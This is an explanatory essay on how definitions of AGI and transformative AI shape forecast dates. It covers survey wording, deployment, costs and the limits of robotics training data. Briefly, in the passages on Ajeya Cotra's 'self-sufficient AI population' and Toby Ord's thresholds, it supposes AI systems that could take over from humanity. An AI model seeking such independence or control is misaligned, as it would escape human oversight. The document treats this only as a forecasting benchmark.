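# How robotics, running costs and deployment time qualify forecasts of transformative AI

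## The four conditions hidden in one forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters have long tried to predict when it will arrive, and most of them give a single date. But the term covers very different machines. It could mean a system as capable as a person that has no body, fills a data centre and costs $1,000 an hour to run, or an equally capable robot worker that any factory can order by the thousand, at an affordable price, for delivery within days. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, contrasted these two kinds of machine in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023) and asked which of them must exist before we can say we have AGI.

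People have used the term for both. Google DeepMind's researchers grade AI systems on a scale of AGI levels that covers only "non-physical tasks", as Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, so the data-centre system could qualify without a body. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, used a much stricter definition for an essay contest on the subject. It meant AI that could learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them at roughly human cost or less. Two entrants, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took this to mean the robot worker, with systems already at work at scale and robot bodies wherever the work needs them.

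Other definitions fall somewhere between. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has collected a list of them, including two from OpenAI. One describes systems "generally smarter than humans", and the other describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they think nobody can define or measure it, while others suspect that companies like it because a vague goal makes it easy to claim great progress.

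### What each condition means, and what would show that it holds

The data-centre system and the robot worker are equally clever, but they differ in whether they have a body, what they cost and how many are at work. Intelligence, a body, cost and numbers are therefore four separate conditions that a forecast of "AGI" may or may not include.

Cognitive superiority is the condition that an AI system does thinking work, the kind people do through a computer, better than skilled people. The comparison is with skilled people because employers don't hire at random. On DeepMind's scale, as Todd describes it, a "competent" AGI beats the median skilled person, an "expert" one beats nine in ten, and a "superintelligent" one beats everybody.

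Exam results are weak evidence that an AI system can do a job. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Newman points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Exams are easy to mark because they leave out most of what makes the real job hard. Newman would rather measure the share of paid jobs on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork that an AI system completes alone. But he notes that people stop advertising jobs once AI can do them, so the share would stay near zero however good the systems became. A fixed set of real jobs, chosen in advance and also given to skilled people, avoids that problem until the answers leak into the training data of later systems.

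Embodiment is the condition that AI can act on the physical world through robots or other machines it controls. Newman's proposed test is for a robot to walk into a random house and do the laundry. Neither the robot nor its developers may have seen the house before, and the robot gets about as much help as a house-sitter would (a short talk with the owner about where things are). It has to succeed in several different homes. A film of a robot folding shirts in its maker's laboratory would not pass, because the engineers can arrange the room to suit the robot.

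Affordability is the condition that running the system costs no more than paying people for the same result. Most of the running cost of a purely digital system is inference, which means using a trained model to get output. The natural unit is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of AI or robot work that replaces one hour of a competent person's work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count inference, the robot body where the task needs one, and a share of the cost of training. If a person has to check the output, that person's time should be counted too. Evidence of affordability therefore has to compare the full cost of finished work with the wages for the same work, and a developer's price list covers only one part of that cost.

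Comparing a system's running cost with human wages doesn't work when no person could produce the result at any wage. Newman calls a human-level system that costs $1,000 an hour a laboratory curiosity, but he says in a footnote that a superhuman one at that price might be much more.

Deployment means that the system is in routine use at scale, not only demonstrated. It comes about through diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it becomes available. One of Newman's milestones is that AI visibly displaces workers in some named job. Such displacement is good evidence, but it comes late because regulation and ordinary friction hold employers back even when the system works, though employers occasionally adopt a system that is not ready. Displacement is also a stricter condition than deployment, since a hospital could use an AI system on every scan and still keep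 all its radiologists.

### How they come apart

A chess engine beats every human player, runs on an ordinary phone, costs next to nothing and is used by players everywhere. It meets three of the four conditions but is not AGI, because it only plays chess. Newman recalls in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) that early computer scientists assumed a machine would have to master thinking in order to play chess. Programs instead learned to play well by searching through possible moves, with little that resembled general reasoning. Readers of a forecast therefore need to know which work each of the four conditions covers.

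Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give examples of the opposite kind, where the ability is broad but the cost is too high. They imagine machines as intelligent as people that converse, advise governments, and write best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers, but need so much computing power that nobody can afford to use them widely. They also imagine robots that can do most manual work but cost too much to replace low-paid workers. Both would astonish the world, but neither would meet the contest's definition. A fleet of driverless vehicles that ended every driving job would not meet it either, because it would have a body, a low price and wide use, but only for driving.

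A system can also be capable and cheap but unavailable to most people, because its developer gives access only to selected users or withholds it (a restricted release). A machine can also work in the physical world for years before most people can use it. When Newman wrote about driverless cars in 2023, they had covered millions of miles on real roads with nobody at the wheel. He still judged them unready for general use, 16 years after a race for autonomous vehicles had made them look close. Companies have since opened driverless taxi services to the public in several American cities, but during those years, whether "we have self-driving cars" was true depended on which condition the speaker meant.

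### Where the term "transformative AI" came from

Defining advanced AI by its effects on the world avoids the dispute over abilities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) took this approach in 2016, when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for its grants. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

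Karnofsky defined transformative AI as a funder who had to choose between causes. He asked how many people each cause affects and how deeply, and whether AI systems will be conscious or have emotions has little bearing on that. He also wanted to consider systems that fall short of people in most respects. An AI that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to count, and a major advance in surveillance might also count. So he meant the term to be, for the most part, looser than AGI, and looser than superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect that far exceeds people in virtually every domain.

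Karnofsky knew that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition with three routes, any one of which is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
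- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Of the three routes, only the one through jobs requires affordability. If measured by number of jobs, that route also includes much farm, factory and building work, so it requires robots. It does not require deployment, because Karnofsky wrote of systems "capable of" the tasks. His shorter definition does require something to happen in the world, and he conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other.

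Readers have tended to miss how large a change he meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser blamed the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment through recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

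When transformative AI is defined by its effects, whether a system qualifies depends on laws, costs and what people choose to do with it. The same software might count in a world that put it to work but not in one that kept it out of use. Muehlhauser notes that the impact need not have been felt by the forecast year, only more or less "locked in", so a forecast can come true years before anyone could confirm it. The term's meaning also varies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' "transformative AGI" requires robots, low cost and wide use, while Karnofsky's "transformative AI" was looser than AGI. Two forecasters can therefore use the word "transformative" for events that lie decades apart.

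### A map in place of a date

Newman argues that any useful estimate of when AGI will arrive should offer "a map of the rollout, not a single date". The nuclear age, he writes, began at 5:29 in the morning on 16 July 1945, when the first bomb went off in New Mexico, but he expects AGI to arrive gradually, more as online shopping did. He lists ten parameters that such a map has to track. The table shows each one beside the condition it is most relevant to.

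| Newman's parameter | What a forecaster has to settle | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the system matches a mediocre worker, a talented specialist or the best in the world | Cognitive superiority |
| Independence | Whether it works alone or sometimes needs a person's help | Cognitive superiority |
| Speed | How long it takes over a task, compared with a person | Cognitive superiority |
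| Training status | Whether it already knows the job or still has to learn it | Cognitive superiority |
| Physicality | Whether robot bodies exist, and whether they manage only simple tasks in controlled places or also surgery and building sites | Embodiment |
| Cost | What an hour of its work costs | Affordability |
| Availability | Whether there are enough chips and robot bodies for a thousand systems, a million or a billion | Deployment |
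| Real-world applicability | Whether it copes with the messy detail of real workplaces or only passes benchmarks | Deployment |
| Reliability, safety, security and alignment | Whether it holds up in unusual circumstances, resists attack and keeps to its purpose | Deployment |
| Adoption | Whether regulators, customers and cautious firms let it in | Deployment |

Only four of the ten parameters concern how well the system thinks, yet most announcements are about those four. The parameters also affect one another. Developers can to some extent trade speed against quality and cost, and if demand exceeds the supply of chips, the price rises. Progress will also be uneven across kinds of work, so a system may be world-class and fully independent in one job and far from ready for another. A full map would need a separate line for each kind of work.

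Newman expected the whole process to take years and "probably decades", mainly because AI has to make progress on each parameter separately. He has since become less sure of that pace. In January 2025, he wrote in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* that nobody seems to know whether transformational AGI is only a few years off. A map would be useful even if the process took two years instead of twenty, because AI would still advance on the parameters in some order, and anyone preparing for a particular effect would need to know which come first.

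*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, uses a coarser division. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers then checked and revised it. It treats AGI as "a family of related concepts" and separates three stages. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include that ability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states on a significant scale.

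Much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts arises because they date different stages. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Similarly, AI researchers give very different dates in surveys for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), though the two milestones sound alike.

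The three stages leave out price. A system can exist for years and go unused only because it is too expensive, and in the RAND scheme this appears as an unexplained delay between capability and deployment. Forecasters need to know what causes the delay, because running costs tend to fall, while a legal ban or a shortage of robots may not ease at all. Sarma and colleagues are more careful about how long the delay will last. Earlier technologies such as electric power took decades to produce gains in factories, but software spreads almost instantly over the internet, and a capable enough AI system might help deploy itself. They warn decision-makers not to assume that AI will take as long.

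Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasts for years, proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that forecasters should forecast a single milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. The milestone deliberately combines most of the conditions. She means AI systems that, with the chips, power stations and robots that sustain them, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. If AI were able to run the power stations but people still did the work, the milestone would not have been reached. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future, and that a milestone based on ability alone would hide that disagreement.

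Her choice fits her purpose, which is to judge whether AI systems could take over the world, and she grants that other purposes call for other milestones. Price hardly matters for this one, since there would be no people left to hire instead. She also admits that the milestone has no sharp boundary. There may be a period when robots and AI systems do most of the work, people still do occasional jobs along the chain, and no one can tell whether the AI systems could manage without them.

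## How the wording of a forecast question moves the date

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do all human work. Their combined answer was 2042 with one wording of the question and 2098 with the other, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

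AI Impacts recruited everyone in the same way and at the same time, so the 56-year gap must come mostly from the wording of the questions. Other AGI forecasts differ in wording at least as much, and most readers see only the year, without the question behind it.

### What each definition requires

The 2042 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2098 date is for full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include price and physical work, such as bricklaying. Neither requires anyone to have bought the machines, and FAOL doesn't require anyone to have built them.

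An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined HLMI less strictly, as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A system could meet that definition while failing at a large minority of professions and costing more than the workers it matched. Respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

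Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, has two questions about general AI. The one on "weakly general AI" lists tests that a program can take at a computer, including a conversation in which it has to pass for a person. The one on the "first general AI system" adds a physical test, in which a robot has to assemble a model car. The weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), also requires that somebody has "tested, and publicly announced" the system. A system that its developer kept secret would not count, and neither would a capable one that nobody had tested. But the developer does not have to let anyone else use the system.

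The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This sets a very high standard for cognitive work but leaves out robotics.

Definitions from AI developers and researchers are often vaguer because they don't have to settle a bet. OpenAI's Charter uses the standard of "most economically valuable work", but as Sarma and colleagues point out, the phrase leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. If it means most of the wages paid in a rich country, office work makes up much of that, but if it means most of the world's jobs, it has to include a lot of farming and building. Google DeepMind's scale, *Levels of AGI*, avoids this problem by leaving out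 physical work.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of mental ability, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a standard theory of human intelligence and adapts psychologists' tests for each. Sarma and colleagues report overall scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. Long-term memory was one of the weakest areas. The score measures progress but doesn't predict a date, and a system with a full score could still be worse at law than a lawyer.

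The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone called the automated coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Defining ability by what a firm would choose is clever because the firm will weigh the AI's running costs along with its quality. But the choice is hypothetical, and one company's choice is weak evidence of what others could afford. The group also uses a much broader milestone, an AI that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe this AI as able to automate almost all remote thinking work "given adequate resources", which leaves affordability out of the definition.

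| Milestone | Operative words or test | Cognitive superiority | Embodiment | Affordability | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | "for any occupation, machines could be built" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | "most human professions", as well as a typical human | Partly: a typical worker | Partly: many professions are physical | No | No |
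| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Passes a few set tests at a computer | Partly | No | No | No |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Passes set tests, and a robot assembles a model car | Partly | For one job | No | No |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes | No | No | No |
| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | "most economically valuable work" | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
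| AGI (*Levels of AGI*) | "non-physical tasks" | Yes, by grades | No | No | No |
| AGI (*A Definition of AGI*) | Matches a well-educated adult's mental abilities | Partly: not a specialist | No | No | No |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The firm would rather lose its engineers than its AI | For coding | No | Partly, for one firm | No |

None of the ten milestones requires deployment, so none of their dates is a forecast of the year in which AI changes working life.

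Of these milestones, only AI Impacts' HLMI and FAOL clearly require robots and low cost as well as better-than-human thinking. If forecasters went by the definitions alone, they should give both later dates than the rest.

### The dates that forecasters give

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. Each date in the next table is the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

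| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for HLMI. The survey dates come from a combined curve that averages individual forecasts, and AI Impacts noted of the 2023 results that individuals "disagreed a lot".

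For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in these conferences and journals. That may make the forecast dates later, since some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate all the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

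Sarma and colleagues mention a suspicion that people surveyed about AGI tend to place it some 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are asked. The 2024 answer for HLMI fits that pattern, at 18 years away. But the 2016 answer was 45 years and the 2022 answer was 38, so researchers have not given the same distance every time. If the next survey also gives about 18 years, the suspicion will look stronger.

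Metaculus members expect their milestones much sooner. In late October 2025, the median forecast was 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the first general AI system. By 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI gave 23 August 2028 and October 2032. The easier milestone had moved ten months later and the harder one eight months earlier, in a period when AI systems improved quickly. One possible reason the easier milestone moved later is that it depends on someone running a few particular tests and publishing the results, which developers of new systems have little reason to do. Sarma and colleagues argue more broadly that questions on such sites need concrete criteria to settle cleanly, and that these criteria narrow the target and probably make the dates earlier than those of surveys with broad definitions.

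A third Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025, the median answer was 32.8 months. Adding that to the date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the forecast date for the "first general AI system". One reason for this order is that only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against some 1,800 for general AI. Another is that the sum of two medians need not be the median of the sum. The order could still be right, because a superintelligent system might be unable to assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires.

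The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Institute first asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the date assuming this happens.

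The forecast gives a 50% chance by 2050 on the condition that AGI arrives this century, so its date is earlier than an unconditional forecast would give. If the chance of AGI arriving this century is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which happens after 2050. This calculation is rough, because the 2050 and 80% figures are medians that may come from different people. The question is also about what a panel will agree on, so the date includes any time the panel takes to decide.

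In the same survey, the median expert gave 2030 for an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the general public 2037. The experts therefore allow about 20 years between that system and one that beats nine in ten professionals in every desk job. Some of the panel may have answered too cautiously, because METR, the research group whose measurements the question uses, added a new and stronger Anthropic model to its chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

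A looser definition of AGI gives the earliest dates of all. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, states that 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Two thirds of them expected AGI by 2031 or thought it was already here. The sample is small and the poll came almost two years after AI Impacts' latest survey, so wording is probably not the only cause of the difference. But the definition covers only "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, which is far less than "every task", and it doesn't mention robots or cost.

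*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI faster and faster. This could start inside one company, without robots and at a price no ordinary employer would pay, so a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 doesn't contradict a forecast of HLMI in 2042.

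### Why "every task" comes decades before "every occupation"

The survey's wording doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' explanation for the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which is that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If they were right, the 56 years would measure how long researchers think employers take to adopt machines that already work better and cost less.

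FAOL concerns what machines "could be built" to do, so an occupation counts once it is automatable, even if no one has automated it. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. In its summary of the surveys, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* likewise refers to the year when it will "become feasible to automate all tasks or occupations".

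The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is unlikely to be a considered estimate of how long adoption takes, because it changes too much between surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Fourteen months after that, the gap had shrunk by 35 years. Nothing that happened to employers or regulators in those years would justify such changes. Respondents may still have misread the question, since "automation" usually means that machines have actually taken over the work, and a busy researcher could easily give a date for that.

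Cost can't explain the gap either. According to VentureBeat's coverage of the 2023 survey, an occupation counts as automatable if machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers", and the definition of HLMI has the same condition.

Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 survey, but the definition of HLMI they quote is Müller and Bostrom's, which requires machines to do most professions at least as well as a typical human. This makes the gap look less strange than it is, because most professions could reasonably be automated long before every occupation. The researchers who gave 2047 for HLMI, however, were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers.

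With the right definitions, FAOL should not come later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation is automatable. FAOL could come later only if an occupation contained something that is not a task. A hospital nurse moves between dozens of jobs in a shift and has to judge which matters most at each moment, but that judgment is also a task, and "every task" ought to include it. Machines that did each job well but couldn't run the shift would therefore not yet be HLMI.

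Respondents may still picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation". To an AI researcher, a task is often a benchmark that a model completes on a screen and that can be scored, while "occupation" brings to mind plumbers, nurses and cooks. Robotics could therefore account for much of the gap even though both definitions include physical work, if respondents think of that work only when asked about jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's result fits this explanation. Its question also asks about occupations but leaves out the physical ones, and its experts' date is 2050, far closer to the 2042 date for tasks than to the 2098 date for occupations. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups of forecasters differ and the Institute's date is conditional. The Metaculus dates point the other way, since the question with a robot test has a date only about four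 years later than the one without it. However, that test involves assembling one model car, which is much easier than doing every manual job.

AI Impacts asked about HLMI on the assumption that scientific work continues without major disruption. It did not attach this assumption to FAOL, so the possibility of war or economic collapse could push FAOL answers later. AI Impacts also asked the FAOL group about several particular occupations first. People who have just considered when a machine could replace a surgeon are likely to be more cautious about all occupations together. I expect both effects are real, but neither looks large enough to add half a century alone.

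AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to give both dates and nobody predicted a 69-year wait. The researchers asked about occupations gave later dates because their question was worded differently, not because they were more pessimistic by nature than those asked about tasks. Some readers have nevertheless accused the researchers of not thinking because the gap is so large. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether they really expect the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". He pointed out that the machines would also be doing the AI research during that time.

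His criticism still applies to the FAOL answers taken alone. Anyone who expects the last occupation to be automated in the 22nd century must think either that machines will not match human researchers for many decades, or that machines that do match them will make little difference to the remaining problems. Few respondents can have worked through that choice in the minute or two they spend on a survey question.

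The gap also depends on which probability is compared. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years. At 50%, the gap was 69 years. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about how long the milestone might take than about how soon it might come. A 50% date that far away depends heavily on the respondents who gave very late dates, and small changes in their answers can move it by decades.

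Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. Both questions should produce the same curve, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects within a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

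Portfolio reports that AI Impacts finds the reason for the gap unclear but thinks differences in definition and framing explain part of it. On the evidence, most of the gap is probably a framing effect, and the word "occupation" most likely makes people think of robotics. AI Impacts' analysis of the surveys treats the two questions as measures of much the same event and combines them. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range reflects what the researchers know better than either median does.

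### Which dates can be compared

The safest comparison is between answers to the same question at different times. AI Impacts recruited from the same six conferences and journals in 2023 and 2024, and the forecast date for HLMI moved five years closer in 14 months. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret because AI Impacts recruited from only two conferences in 2022, so some of the change could come from who answered.

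Dates for different milestones are comparable only if one milestone clearly includes the other and the same people forecast both. HLMI requires nearly everything that the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI does, though it compares AI with workers in general rather than the best tenth, and it also requires robots and low cost. HLMI should therefore come later, yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put it eight years earlier than the Institute's respondents put AGI. The definitions can't explain that order, so the two groups must either disagree about AI itself or have read their questions loosely.

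Forecasts that name similar years can also disagree widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043, while AI Impacts' researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The definitions of the two milestones differ mainly on deployment. The rest of the gap between the forecasts is a dispute about how soon capable and cheap machines will exist, which better wording would not settle.

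The philosopher Toby Ord argues against always choosing the most precise definition. He compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point at from a distance but much less useful as a landmark up close. He forecasts when AI could cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress.

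A critic replied that these examples are all vague and very different from one another. People would argue for years about whether AI could take over, just as they have argued about whether AGI has arrived. Milestones that others can check would ground the debate in something measurable.

Ord agreed that his examples are vague and could happen at different times. But he wants to know how long people have to act, for example to work out how to keep advanced AI under control. If he asked a checkable question instead, such as when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would still need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline he cares about. The 99% threshold also makes the forecast depend on the last 1% of jobs. The law or personal relationships may reserve some of those for people, but that has almost no bearing on the danger.

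Ord is right that precision can lead a forecaster to predict the wrong event, but nobody can score a forecast of his own threshold, so the result can't show who forecasts well. He wants to avoid the second forecast, but he makes it implicitly whenever he uses evidence about remote jobs or software tasks to judge how close the danger is. If he wrote it down as a separate step, critics could see whether they disagree with him about what AI will be able to do or about what will follow from it.

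## Physical work and the state of robotics

A forecast of when AI could do today's remote jobs leaves out everyone who cooks, cleans, nurses or builds. To turn it into a forecast for all jobs, a forecaster has to know how much work is physical and how soon robots could do it.

### How much work is physical

The physical share of work depends on whether one counts workers or wages. One method is to add up the workers in occupations that can't be done entirely from home. Adding up their wages instead usually gives a smaller share, because jobs that can be done from home tend to pay more. Take an imaginary economy with six manual workers on $20 an hour and four office workers on $40. Physical work makes up 60% of its jobs but only 43% of its wages. Cheap software that did all the office work would therefore cover 57% of wages, which is enough for Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI,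 but only 40% of jobs.

No single real figure can replace these invented ones, because the physical share of work is larger in poor countries, where more people farm, than in rich ones. Sorting whole occupations also hides the mix of tasks within each one. A nurse, for example, spends part of each shift writing notes. Software could take over the notes, and a count by tasks would record that work as automated, but the hospital would still need the nurse. Unemployment forecasts should therefore use the share of jobs with some physical work that a person has to be there for, which is much larger than the physical share of tasks.

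A robot that can run and do backflips but can't pack a box can do very little paid work. Most physical labour involves handling objects, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) pointed out in a review of humanoid robots. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told the newsletter that solving object handling would unlock more than 90% of the value in robotics.

### Why good reasoning does not give a model control of a body

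General language models can already control robots to some degree. OpenAI did not design its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for the physical world. But when connected to a robotic arm and given video from the robot's point of view, the model can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, according to an Economist article that the Hindustan Times carried in December 2026. Painting tolerates small errors, though. A brush stroke a few millimetres off doesn't ruin the picture, and nothing on the table slips or breaks.

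A language model can work out that a robot filling a glass with coffee should hold the glass upright and not squeeze too hard. But the robot also has to determine how far to turn each joint and how firmly to close its fingers, and correct both many times a second as the glass gets heavier. People make these adjustments without being able to describe them, so the text used to train language models contains very little about them.

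Developers therefore train a different kind of model, called a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Training it requires recordings of movement, which are scarce. The largest openly available set of recordings of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots*, published in August 2026, cites an estimate that a robot will need 100 million hours of training to do a wide variety of daily tasks, nearly 29,000 times as much. The estimate comes without a method, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

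The best recordings come from robots, working alone or under a person's remote control. At a training centre in Wuhan, The Economist's reporter watched a robot copy a young man's hand as he went through the motions of making coffee. Eight hours of this yield about three hours of useful data, because the rest contains mistakes that engineers don't want the robot to learn. An analyst at the bank HSBC puts the cost at 500 to 700 yuan an hour. At that price, 100 million hours would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion to $10 billion. The total would be nearly three times as high if the price is for an hour of recording rather than an hour of useful data.

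Collecting 100 million hours of robot training data would also take time. Around 13,000 humanoids may have gone to Chinese training centres in the first half of 2026. If each produced three useful hours a day, they would need about seven years to reach that total. Doubling the number of robots would halve the time, so it looks as if money can solve the shortage within a decade. Recording people is cheaper than using robots. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years by paying staff and others to track their own movements. But an hour of this data is worth far less, because human limbs move differently from robotic ones and somebody has to label each movement by hand.

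Simulation can get round the shortage for walking. Developers build a virtual copy of the robot, let it try to walk millions of times and reward it when it succeeds. The robotics company Figure says it gets years of practice this way in a few hours, and the resulting model works on the physical robot. The floor hardly moves or changes shape under a robot's foot, so the simulation is close to reality.

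Objects are harder to simulate because they move, bend and slip when a robot touches them. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. It learned nothing when they rewarded it only for driving in the nail, because random movements almost never do that. With rewards for intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer, it learned the task in 50 hours of training, and 25 human demonstrations cut that to about six. The robot trained without demonstrations also learned an awkward grip that probably would not work in reality, partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. Roboticists call this kind of error the sim-to-real gap.

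The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulations. It trained a model on 5,704 hours of simulated movement in 94,200 virtual settings, and the model could put an apple on a plate in the real world. The researchers attempted only rigid and jointed objects. Handling cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts remains unsolved, and much kitchen, laundry and assembly work consists of this.

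Touch adds a further difficulty, because a film of someone picking up an egg doesn't record how hard they pressed, so some data collectors now put gloves with sensors on people. The Economist article in the Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match human hands for dexterity but not for sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch, and Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, says robot hands cannot match that.

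A robot that has learned a movement must then repeat it hundreds of times a day for years. One that packs 500 boxes a day and gets 99% of them right fails five times a day, and someone has to be nearby to fix the mistakes. At 99.9%, it fails every other day on average. Long jobs are harder because an error at any step can spoil the whole job. A robot that completes each step of a ten-step job 95% of the time finishes the whole job only about 60% of the time.

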